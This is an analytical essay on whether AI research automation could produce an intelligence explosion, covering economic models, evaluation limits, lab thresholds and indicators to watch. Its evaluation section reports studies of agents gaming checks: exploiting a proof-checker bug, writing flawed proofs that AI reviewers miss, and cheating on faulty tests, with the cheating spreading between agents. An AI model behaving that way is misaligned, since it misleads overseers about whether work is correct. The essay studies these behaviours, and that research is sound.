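| 3.5× | All stages of training | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10× | All stages of training | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, the 9% gain would already be enough. Research effort may be growing faster than threefold now that laboratories run so many coding agents, which would lower the returns and raise the break-even point. The calculation also leaves out revenue. Better models earn more, which pays for more chips, so a company's progress could accelerate even if software alone could not sustain it. That acceleration would be slower because data centres take years to build.

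### Naam's case against an explosion

Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) is the fullest popular case for the sceptics. Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, is superhuman in some narrow fields, and will progress extremely rapidly compared with almost any other technology. But he calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

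He begins with the gap between AI's benchmark scores and its results on tasks from OpenAI's staff. He then argues that large increases in the use of AI bring sharply diminishing returns, as when many more agents or lines of code produce only a much smaller increase in useful results.

Naam also points out that the industry has needed exponentially more money and compute to keep progress steady. Since problems get harder as researchers solve the easy ones, better AI may be necessary just to maintain the present pace. He saw no sign in September that progress was speeding up. He therefore expected fast improvement to continue, but no sudden jump to superintelligence soon. He adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that better data are needed.

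Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, anticipates the reply about multiplying AI workers and doubts that large groups of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains in ability. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts that loss and repetition in research will grow as laboratories apply more compute and agents to a problem. The experiments with groups of agents support both views for work that is hard to divide, but not for large sets of separate, checkable tasks.

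Other economists have reached the same conclusion in a different way. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) describes an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They infer that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

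### The answers to Naam

Of Naam's claims, the one that progress is not accelerating has held up worst. Less than six weeks after his essay, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and Garicano and Imas also see an acceleration. METR's staff had looked inside a leading laboratory for the kind of obstacle Naam describes, and they reported no visible bottleneck for the coming year. Still, a bottleneck may become visible only after other steps have sped up. Anthropic also removed the details about bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders cannot tell how hard METR looked at each one.

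The rising cost of progress is a better argument against an intelligence explosion, but it isn't conclusive. Ideas would get harder to find even during an explosion, but AI would supply the extra research effort. Past spending shows how quickly the difficulty rises, but it doesn't show whether automated labour could keep up, because it mostly paid for people and chips when AI did little of the research.

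Patel answers that today's AI systems already work at about ten times human speed, and that automated researchers would also work around the clock. Faster researchers can get through a series of steps sooner even when each step depends on the last, which adding more researchers would not achieve. But working faster does not shorten a training run that occupies the available chips for two weeks.

Naam's estimate that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself is probably too pessimistic, or at least too precise. His chart of the loop's strength cites a model from the Elasticity Institute, but Cunningham and colleagues, who belong to that institute, calculate a shortfall of a factor of about 1.7. The survey figure of 3% a point would give a factor of 5, at the lower end of Naam's range, and the highest estimate of algorithmic progress would remove the shortfall. Naam is right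 that nobody has shown the loop to be self-sustaining. The evidence that it will remain far from self-sustaining for years is much weaker, since the gain from each new model appears to be growing.

### Observations that would separate the two sides

The most direct evidence would be the effect of better AI on research productivity when staff and compute stay the same. By Cunningham and colleagues' central figures, a self-sustaining loop requires that productivity to double with every 4.5-point gain on the capability index. At the current estimate of a 9% increase per point, doubling takes about 8 points. It would be strong evidence against Naam's view if controlled trials, rather than staff's impressions of their own speed, showed productivity doubling in fewer than 4.5 points across several successive models.

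Separating the effect of compute is harder. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But in the CES formula with equal weights, doubling labour alone raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, and few managers could tell a 33% gain from a 46% one. A hundredfold increase in labour would double effort if σ is 0.5 and raise it 30-fold if σ is 2. A laboratory could test this by giving a few teams a hundred times as many AI researchers as other teams, with the same number of chips for experiments.

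A slowdown in investment would provide a similar test for the whole industry. If spending on chips stopped growing and experiments were the limit, then under the assumptions of Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic efficiency should improve by about 1.4 times a year instead of three times. If efficiency kept tripling each year or improved faster while the supply of chips grew slowly, AI labour would have to be replacing experiments, and the strongest economic objection to an intelligence explosion would fail.

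## Evaluation, new concepts, physical experiments and deliberate delay

Even if AI labour could make up for scarce chips, a laboratory would still need to know whether each new system was better than the last. Laboratories build on whichever variants score best, so recursive improvement raises whatever the score measures. Genewein and colleagues think progress could stall, or produce systems that are good only at scoring well, unless evaluation methods improve as fast as the systems do.

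### Scores that stop working

Good tests are already hard to write. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that people reviewing the FrontierMath problems for Epoch AI found errors in 42% of them, so a model could lose points for a correct answer. Epoch AI revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12.

A checker that is right almost every time can still fail on hard problems. For example, a checker might accept every correct solution and one in every thousand wrong ones. If a model gets a tenth of its attempts right, fewer than 1% of the accepted solutions are wrong. If it gets one attempt in 10,000 right, about ten of every eleven accepted solutions are wrong, and training on them teaches the model to produce wrong solutions that the checker accepts. Adding AI workers doesn't help, because they produce correct and wrong solutions in the same proportion.

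Using AI to check work creates a similar problem. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a system in which some agents write mathematical arguments and others review them. When an agent could not fix a flawed argument, the pressure to satisfy the reviewers sometimes led it to write a version that was still wrong, but with errors the reviewers could no longer detect.

Agents also learn these tricks from one another. Paglieri and colleagues (2026) had a group of agents prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. As Genewein and colleagues describe it, one agent discovered that a bug in the automated proof checker let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and others soon copied the method. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and then staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating. Paglieri and colleagues think these agents could have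 contained it if they had been able to punish cheats or call in the experimenters.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to measure how cheating spreads. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer. The rules forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could fail the test or report it. The table gives results for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

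| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked "accepted" | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had checked, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

The last row is the most troubling for anyone who hopes better checking will solve the problem. The AI reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that then saw a cheat still cheated themselves. Vaid suggests that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, and that even a rejected cheat shows other agents a method that passes the test.

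In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Other results were more encouraging. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Early warnings from honest agents also worked well. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted the cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and gave every agent a faulty test, so the figures measure how cheating spreads once it starts, not how often it would start in a real laboratory.

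Mathematics has the best defence, because the program Lean can check a formal proof of any length. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), by a forensic psychiatrist who does mathematics independently, describes a long proof that a journal's referee declined to check for mistakes, suggesting that it be translated into Lean instead. The author spent several months translating it, with AI agents doing most of the typing, and found a gap in the proof. But Lean cannot judge whether a theorem is worth proving, and hardly any other field has such a reliable checker.

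Genewein and colleagues propose two other ways to score systems that surpass their human judges. Systems could compete against each other or set each other problems, since a contest has a winner however strong the players are. But nobody knows how to build a set of contests that measures general ability. Developers could also score systems by real achievements, such as scientific discoveries, but these are rare, so scoring would be slow and noisy.

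The evaluation problem is therefore unlikely to stop AI from improving at programming and mathematics. But it could stop recursive improvement in work such as strategy, law or choosing research directions, where a persuasive wrong answer looks like a right one. A laboratory might then build an AI researcher that is superhuman in most technical respects and still have no reliable way to train an ASI, which has to be superhuman in virtually every field.

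### Whether AI can form new concepts

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind and one of Genewein's co-authors, has proposed a limit called the *abstraction barrier*. People formed concepts such as force by dealing with the physical world, and only then put them into words and equations. In Lerchner's view, a model that learns from the words and equations can recombine those concepts but cannot form fundamentally new ones.

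Lerchner's reasons are philosophical. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) argues that matter does not compute by itself, and that AI therefore cannot be conscious. On this view, the continuously varying voltages in a chip count as ones and zeros only because someone with experiences has decided to divide them up that way. Even if that is right, it does not by itself show that a system without experiences cannot find a useful new concept. There is some evidence that one can, at least in chess, which is much simpler than the real world. In 2025 Lisa Schut and colleagues reported extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero, which had never studied human games, and teaching them to four grandmasters.

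*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on consciousness. Zahavy distinguishes deduction (working out what follows from premises), induction (generalising from many examples) and abduction (inventing an explanation). Einstein had too few observations to arrive at general relativity by induction, and nobody can deduce a theory's starting assumptions. Zahavy thinks a language model could have done the deductions if given Einstein's assumptions, but could not have come up with them. He expects models that simulate the physical world to help, so in his view the limit applies to current methods and not to AI in general.

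Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment in which developers train a modern model on the usual amount of text, all of it from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. They are surely right, but no person in 1680 could have done it either. Physicists needed 228 years and many experiments to get from Newton's *Principia* to general relativity. A fairer test would also let the model run experiments and let later models build on its results.

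Hassabis proposed an easier version in February 2026, in which researchers train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Researchers have to train new models on old texts because telling a current model to ignore later knowledge does not reliably work, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out.

*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on texts from before 1900. Hla gave it descriptions of experiments that had puzzled physicists of the time. One of its answers about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. The model didn't develop the idea, and most of its answers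 were failures that imitated the language of old physics.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger model, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Given a few examples of code in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, it can write some correct programs, but only one-line programs or slight variations on the examples. It also has information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, so its training data must include some later text. This leakage could easily make such a model look like a genius. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leakage by asking models about 2,344 historical events from before and after their cutoff dates.

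We can learn little about the abstraction barrier from these failures because the models are so weak. Levine and colleagues' model has 13 billion parameters, so by the usual rule of thumb its training took about 2 × 10²² operations, a fifteenth of GPT-3's and a thousandth of GPT-4's. They think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model like the original ChatGPT. A historical model as capable as today's leading ones may be impossible to train by present methods, because people had not yet written enough text.

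Invented worlds avoid that shortage, and *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes using them to test whether AI can discover simple hidden laws. 张 reports that in one such experiment, Sendhil Mullainathan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but it came up with a different, wrong law for each system instead of finding Newton's.

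Yet Mullainathan considers AI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture a conceptual advance. 张 reports him as saying that the AI introduced some small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force, though it also drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature. AI may also do without some of the concepts people use. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), a test of AI on research-level mathematics, reviewers accepted one AI proof as correct and complete although it followed the human solution "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

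This year's discoveries count against a strict barrier, under which AI could form no new concepts at all, but they do not show that AI can produce a concept as new as calculus or the quantum. If it can't, large groups of AGIs could still become superhuman through speed and numbers, as Genewein and colleagues suggest, but they would depend on people for the deepest ideas. This limit could keep AI below ASI in some sciences for a long time. It is much less likely to stop AI from improving AI, because many valuable advances in that field have combined ideas researchers already had.

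### Experiments that take as long as they take

An AI system can propose a drug in seconds, but someone still has to make it and test it. In biology, experiments can run only as fast as the organism grows or ages. Human cells in a dish divide about once a day. Mice live for two to three years, so it takes about that long to find out whether a drug extends their lives. In chip-making, a silicon wafer spends roughly three months going through more than a thousand steps, and a new factory takes years to build. Robots can practise in fast simulations, but cloth, liquids and friction are hard to simulate, so developers still have to test robots on real objects in real time.

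A fixed delay in every round limits how much recursive improvement can speed up. Suppose again that the first round takes 26 weeks and each later one half as long as the last, but that every round also needs new chips that take 12 weeks to make. Ten rounds then take about 172 weeks instead of 52, and no round can be shorter than 12 weeks. If each round brings the same percentage gain, growth eventually becomes exponential. It could still be very fast, but it would not head towards infinity within a finite time, as hyperbolic growth does.

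Laboratories can avoid some of the waiting by running many experiments at once. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) notes that automated laboratories, in which AI chooses the experiments and robots carry them out, also shorten the time between experiments. Sometimes prediction can replace the experiment. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts in minutes the shapes of many proteins that used to take months or years to determine, but it learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out over half a century. Fields without comparable data have to collect it before they can make such predictions.

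Physical experiments can therefore slow the transition but probably not stop it. They hardly slow a loop that improves software on existing chips, so AI could become superhuman at AI research without them. They matter more for ASI as Genewein and colleagues define it, because a machine that had to match ten years of experts' work in one year could not finish a five-year medical trial in that time.

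Using a discovery also takes time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from the development of products, their adoption, and the reorganisation of work around them. They compare AI with electricity, which transformed factories only after owners had spent decades redesigning buildings and jobs around electric motors. They expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. In a guide that September, they restated the argument and stressed that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable, and that AI's benefits and harms come when people deploy it rather than when developers build it.

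Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for hospitals and government offices, but weaker for AI laboratories, which can use a new model as soon as it is ready and have strong reasons to reorganise their work around it. Slow adoption elsewhere would affect the laboratories mainly by reducing the revenue that pays for chips, and so far revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections. That prediction still holds, but only narrowly, because AI systems have since roughly caught up with superforecasters.

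### Choosing to slow down

People could also decide to slow AI down. Genewein and colleagues think a large accident, or a credible near miss, could make further scaling politically or commercially impossible even if it remained technically possible. Some researchers want to slow down before such an accident happens. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

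Anthropic's pretraining delay of at least six weeks is the clearest voluntary step so far. In its December reaction to Amodei's November essay, the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its competitors are continuing their work.

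As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This wait could matter more if progress accelerates. It adds little to a six-month round of improvement, but in the accelerating loop above it would stretch ten rounds from 52 weeks to 72, and later rounds could never take less than two weeks. But a company that waits while its rivals do not may lose its lead.

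Governments could remove that disadvantage by making everyone wait, but they have agreed on very little. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI under human control. Axios reported that after a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The dialogue and channel would help in an emergency, but they do not limit what anyone may train. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to spend no more than a year developing a global framework with independent oversight. A framework that takes a year to write could arrive late, because two to three months of fast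 progress can change a great deal.

An agreement would be easier to enforce on the largest training runs than on research. Inspectors can find a data centre that uses a gigawatt of electricity, and very few companies make advanced chips. But a fixed limit on the compute for one run would weaken over time. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a run at the limit in three years would achieve as much as a run 27 times its size does today. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or also restrict algorithmic research, which needs far fewer chips and is much easier to hide.

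A strict agreement enforced by both the United States and China could stop the transition to superintelligence for as long as it lasted, whatever AI was technically capable of. Political choice is therefore potentially the most powerful limit, though it is currently one of the weakest. Genewein and colleagues describe coordinated international rules as an elusive and perhaps unrealistic goal, because states that hold back fear losing economic and military power to those that don't. A serious accident could quickly change how states weigh that risk, but nobody can forecast when one will happen or whether governments would respond by stopping development or racing harder.

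## Choosing and reading the indicators

A government that wanted to slow AI down before an accident would have to notice a dangerous acceleration early enough to act. Genewein and colleagues recommend tracking numerical indicators of research automation. They call this a "relatively modest measure" with potentially large benefits. The indicators have to distinguish between steady growth, an intelligence explosion, and a temporary acceleration caused by a one-time change, such as a jump in model size.

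### Capability and research automation

The slope of a capability index is the number of points it gains per unit of time. Comparing two slopes assumes that a point means the same everywhere on the scale, as a degree Celsius does. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. Suppose the time horizon of AI models rises from one hour to two, and then to four. The two steps are equal if measured in doublings, but the second is twice as large if measured in hours. Whether progress is "twice as fast" therefore depends partly on the scale.

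Time horizons and an index can also give conflicting results for the same model. On Anthropic's own index, a preview of its Mythos model represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd reasoned in the spring that, if so, the model's 80% time horizon should be about six hours, and named this as a key result to watch. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes. That result alone gave good reason to doubt the acceleration, but by November METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

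The usual measure of research automation is the share of code that AI writes. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes over 80% of the code Anthropic merges. In May, Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's hardest and least-specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. These gains are impressive, but the share of automated work can understate the most important step. Automating the last 5% of researchers' work would raise that share by only five points, but it would remove the limit that Amdahl's law sets on the overall speedup.

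The fraction of projects in which a person had to step in is a better guide if the projects stay equally hard and people keep checking them. A company could halve that fraction by checking less.

Surveys are easy to run but unreliable. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos made them about four times as productive, while Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated the true gain at about 1.6 times. Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the exact survey question, how long people spent answering, and what the company's leaders believed.

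### Inputs, output and wider effects

Data on inputs help explain why progress sped up. A laboratory that raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of its training compute can do fifty times as much of it without buying more chips, but it can make that increase only once. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the rapid growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November update showed no slowdown yet.

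Headcount can mislead in either direction. A laboratory that fully automated its research could cut its staff, but before that point each person may become more valuable, because the steps people still do limit how fast the rest of the work can go. Rising headcount is therefore weak evidence against automation.

Algorithmic efficiency is the compute an older method needed to reach a given score, divided by the compute a newer method needs. If the requirement falls from 10²⁵ operations to 2 × 10²⁴ in a year, efficiency has grown fivefold. But the gain can depend on how much compute is used. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶, so a laboratory that only bought more chips could seem to have found better algorithms. Efficiency can also rise while the best attainable score stays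 the same.

The time between model generations is easy to observe. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5 and announced Mythos two months later. But companies can easily manipulate this interval because they decide what to call a new model and when to release it. The time needed to gain a fixed number of index points is more informative. Gaining seven points takes six months at 14 points a year, and about three months at Anthropic's recent rate of 29 points a year.

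Todd's favourite indicator is revenue, because customers rarely pay for something useless. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew fast enough to multiply it 81 times in a year, a pace the supply of chips could not have sustained. Some of that growth came at competitors' expense, so the whole industry's revenue is a better measure than one company's.

The price of renting chips is a less obvious signal. An H100 rents for about $2 an hour and can run roughly ten copies of a model like GPT-5. If each copy could replace an office worker paid $50 an hour, companies would bid the price far above $2. Rental prices normally fall, so a long rise would suggest that AI labour was becoming much more valuable, although a chip shortage would also raise them. Economy-wide productivity, or output per hour worked, will probably respond last.

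### Fourteen measurements inside the laboratories

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at GovAI, sets out the most complete plan for collecting such data. It proposes fourteen metrics, several of which track whether people can still oversee the research.

| Metric | What it measures | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| AI R&D evaluations | Scores on research tasks | Companies, outside evaluators |
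| Controlled comparisons | People, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Companies, research groups |
| Oversight tests | Share of planted sabotage that safeguards catch | Companies |
| Misalignment evaluations | Tendency to deceive, sabotage or cheat | Companies, outside evaluators |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in compute needed for a fixed score | Companies; outsiders roughly |
| Staff surveys | Reported AI use and productivity gains | Companies, using outsiders' questions |
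| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as launching a training run | Companies, reporting privately to governments |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on research and on directing or checking AI | Companies, using outsiders' software |
| Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI's work, and when people found them | Companies |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | Companies, reporting privately to governments |
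| Headcount | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Companies; outsiders from public profiles |
| Use of compute | Split between training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Companies, governments; outsiders roughly |
| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of R&D spending | Companies, reporting privately to governments |
| Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Companies |

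The capital share is among the easiest indicators to calculate. A laboratory that spends $6 billion on research compute and $2 billion on salaries and everything else has a share of 75%. The share rises when agents replace staff, but also when chips get more expensive or training runs get larger. Data on how the compute was used would help separate these causes. If internal agents use a growing fraction of the compute while the fraction serving customers stays the same, automation is the more likely explanation.

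Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of the metrics lag behind events, and that companies might understate automation to avoid regulation. They suggest having independent groups corroborate the results and publishing industry-wide totals where one company's figures would reveal too much. It is also unclear how anyone should respond to a given reading. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that companies have not said what values of their automation metrics would make them limit the work.

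### The thresholds laboratories have set

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for handling catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for the pace of progress. The current version has been in force since 8 July 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways the company can reach the threshold. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other, the "dramatic acceleration" test, is to observe or expect two years' worth of progress in one year.

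For that test, the company compares the pace of progress with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without significant help from AI, and with the pace it would expect now without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely if the trend continues. If the earlier rate was 15 index points a year, the new rate must be about 30. METR's estimate of 29 almost meets that threshold. METR guesses that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, which could still pass the test because AI does not have to account for the whole doubling.

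On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argued on 6 November that it already had, and on 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before the declaration, Anthropic had reported in the system card for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. That finding is compatible with the declaration, which concerned the company's overall progress rather than a single model.

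Cotra was therefore right about the outcome, but the declaration is weaker confirmation of a doubling than it sounds. It rests on forecasts that outsiders cannot see, and most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. It is still sensible to let expectations count, because Anthropic admits that it has previously noticed an acceleration only afterwards, and a rule that required proof would take effect too late.

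OpenAI's 2025 framework sets a lower bar for its "High" level of AI self-improvement. A model reaches that level if it helps as much as giving every researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have in 2024. If that assistant were as productive as the researcher, labour uplift would be about 2, and by the earlier square-root calculation, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast. Gemini 4 Argon did not reach the warning levels in Google DeepMind's framework, which calls for strong security around models that could significantly accelerate AI development. The three companies could report different results even if their models were equally useful to researchers.

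### Four ways the readings go wrong

Saturation can make rapid progress look like a slowdown. On a test of 100 questions, a model that knows 98% of the material will often score from 95 to 100, so its successor has almost no room to show an improvement. Benzinga (2026) reports that in August Anthropic became less confident that the pace of its research had not yet doubled, because its most concrete evaluations had begun to saturate.

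*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may optimise its models more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores compared with Epoch AI's independent evaluations. METR had suggested nearly the reverse when it compared Anthropic with other developers. Outsiders could learn more from new tests that the developers have never seen.

A trend fitted to only a few models can be very imprecise. Epoch AI's range for one Claude model implies a standard error of about 2.2 index points. If a laboratory releases four models evenly over six months and each score has an independent error of that size, the 95% margin on the slope is about ±12 points a year. A measured slope of 26 points a year could then come from a true slope of 14. With sixteen models over two years, the margin shrinks to less than ±2. Errors that affect every model in the same way would cancel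 out, so the true margins may be smaller.

The last problem is that METR saw evidence it could not publish, including Anthropic's forecasts for future models. Amodei wants legislation to require audits and embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a laboratory with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. The evaluators would know more, but this would not help readers unless they could also publish a minimum set of figures, or at least give them to a regulator.

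### A worked reading

Suppose a laboratory publishes the following figures, all of them invented, for two successive half-years.

| Reading | Usual half-year | First half-year | Second half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index points gained | 7.5 | 13 | 14 |
| Growth in training compute | 2× | 5× | 2× |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 1.7× | 1.7× | 5× |
| Week-long projects that needed human direction | 90% | 85% | 50% |
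| AI's research proposals that staff thought worth pursuing | 2% | 3% | 15% |

The index rose almost equally fast in both half-years, but for different reasons. In the first, the laboratory trained a much larger model, and its algorithms improved no faster than usual. In the second, compute grew at its normal rate while efficiency jumped and people had to direct much less of the work.

A reader can use Bayes' rule to turn these figures into probabilities. The reader starts with a probability for each course, multiplies it by an estimate of how likely that course was to produce that half-year's whole set of readings, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

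| | Steady growth | Temporary acceleration | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial belief | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Chance of the first readings | 10% | 40% | 15% |
| Belief after six months | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| Chance of the second readings | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| Belief after a year | 4% | 48% | 48% |

After the first half-year, the products are 5%, 12% and 3%, which rescale to 25%, 60% and 15%. Although the index has risen nearly twice as fast as usual, belief in an explosion falls because a one-off increase in compute explains the readings better. The second half-year's readings make an explosion as likely as a temporary acceleration. They leave the question open because a single important discovery could also make efficiency jump once. If every reading had instead returned to normal, with chances of 20%, 40% and 2%, belief in an explosion would have dropped to about 1%.

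The chances are judgements that people will disagree about, and the result also depends on starting beliefs. A sceptic who began with 50%, 45% and 5% and accepted the same chances would end the year thinking an explosion only about 14% likely. Someone who could see only the index would see two fast half-years and have little way to tell the last two courses apart.

### What to watch

No laboratory publishes a full set of indicators, so the current values below come from different companies and dates. The last three columns are rough guides for readings that last at least a year.

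| Indicator | Present value | Steady growth | Temporary acceleration | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of Anthropic's index | About 29 points a year, up from 15 | Stays near 29 | Falls back towards 15 | Passes 40 and keeps rising |
| Length of task AI completes half the time | About a working week, doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling time stays the same | Doubling time returns to about seven months | Doubling time keeps shrinking, even for work that needs judgement |
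| R&D work AI does with only high-level supervision | 26% at Anthropic in August | Rises slowly | Jumps, then stalls | Nears 100%, including the choice of research directions |
| Successful four-to-eight-hour tasks that needed human intervention | More than half at OpenAI | Falls slowly | Falls, then levels off | Below 10%, even for week-long projects |
| Compute for experiments | No public figure | Grows in line with progress | Jumps shortly before scores do | Grows no faster, while progress speeds up |
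| Research staff at leading laboratories | Growing about 2.4× a year | Keeps growing | Keeps growing | Levels off or falls, while progress speeds up |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Growing 3–6× a year | Stays in that range | Rises above it, then returns | Passes 10× a year and keeps rising |
| Time between major models | Two to three months at Anthropic in early 2026 | Stays about the same | Shortens once | Keeps shortening, with equally large gains |
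| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $100 billion a year by July 2026 | Grows at a steady percentage | Surges, then slows | Growth keeps speeding up until chips run short |
| Price of renting AI chips | Rose 30% in four months in early 2026 | Resumes its usual fall | Rises until supply catches up | Keeps rising despite rapidly growing supply |
| Economy-wide productivity | No clear effect yet | Rises gradually | Rises gradually | Rises sharply, but probably late |
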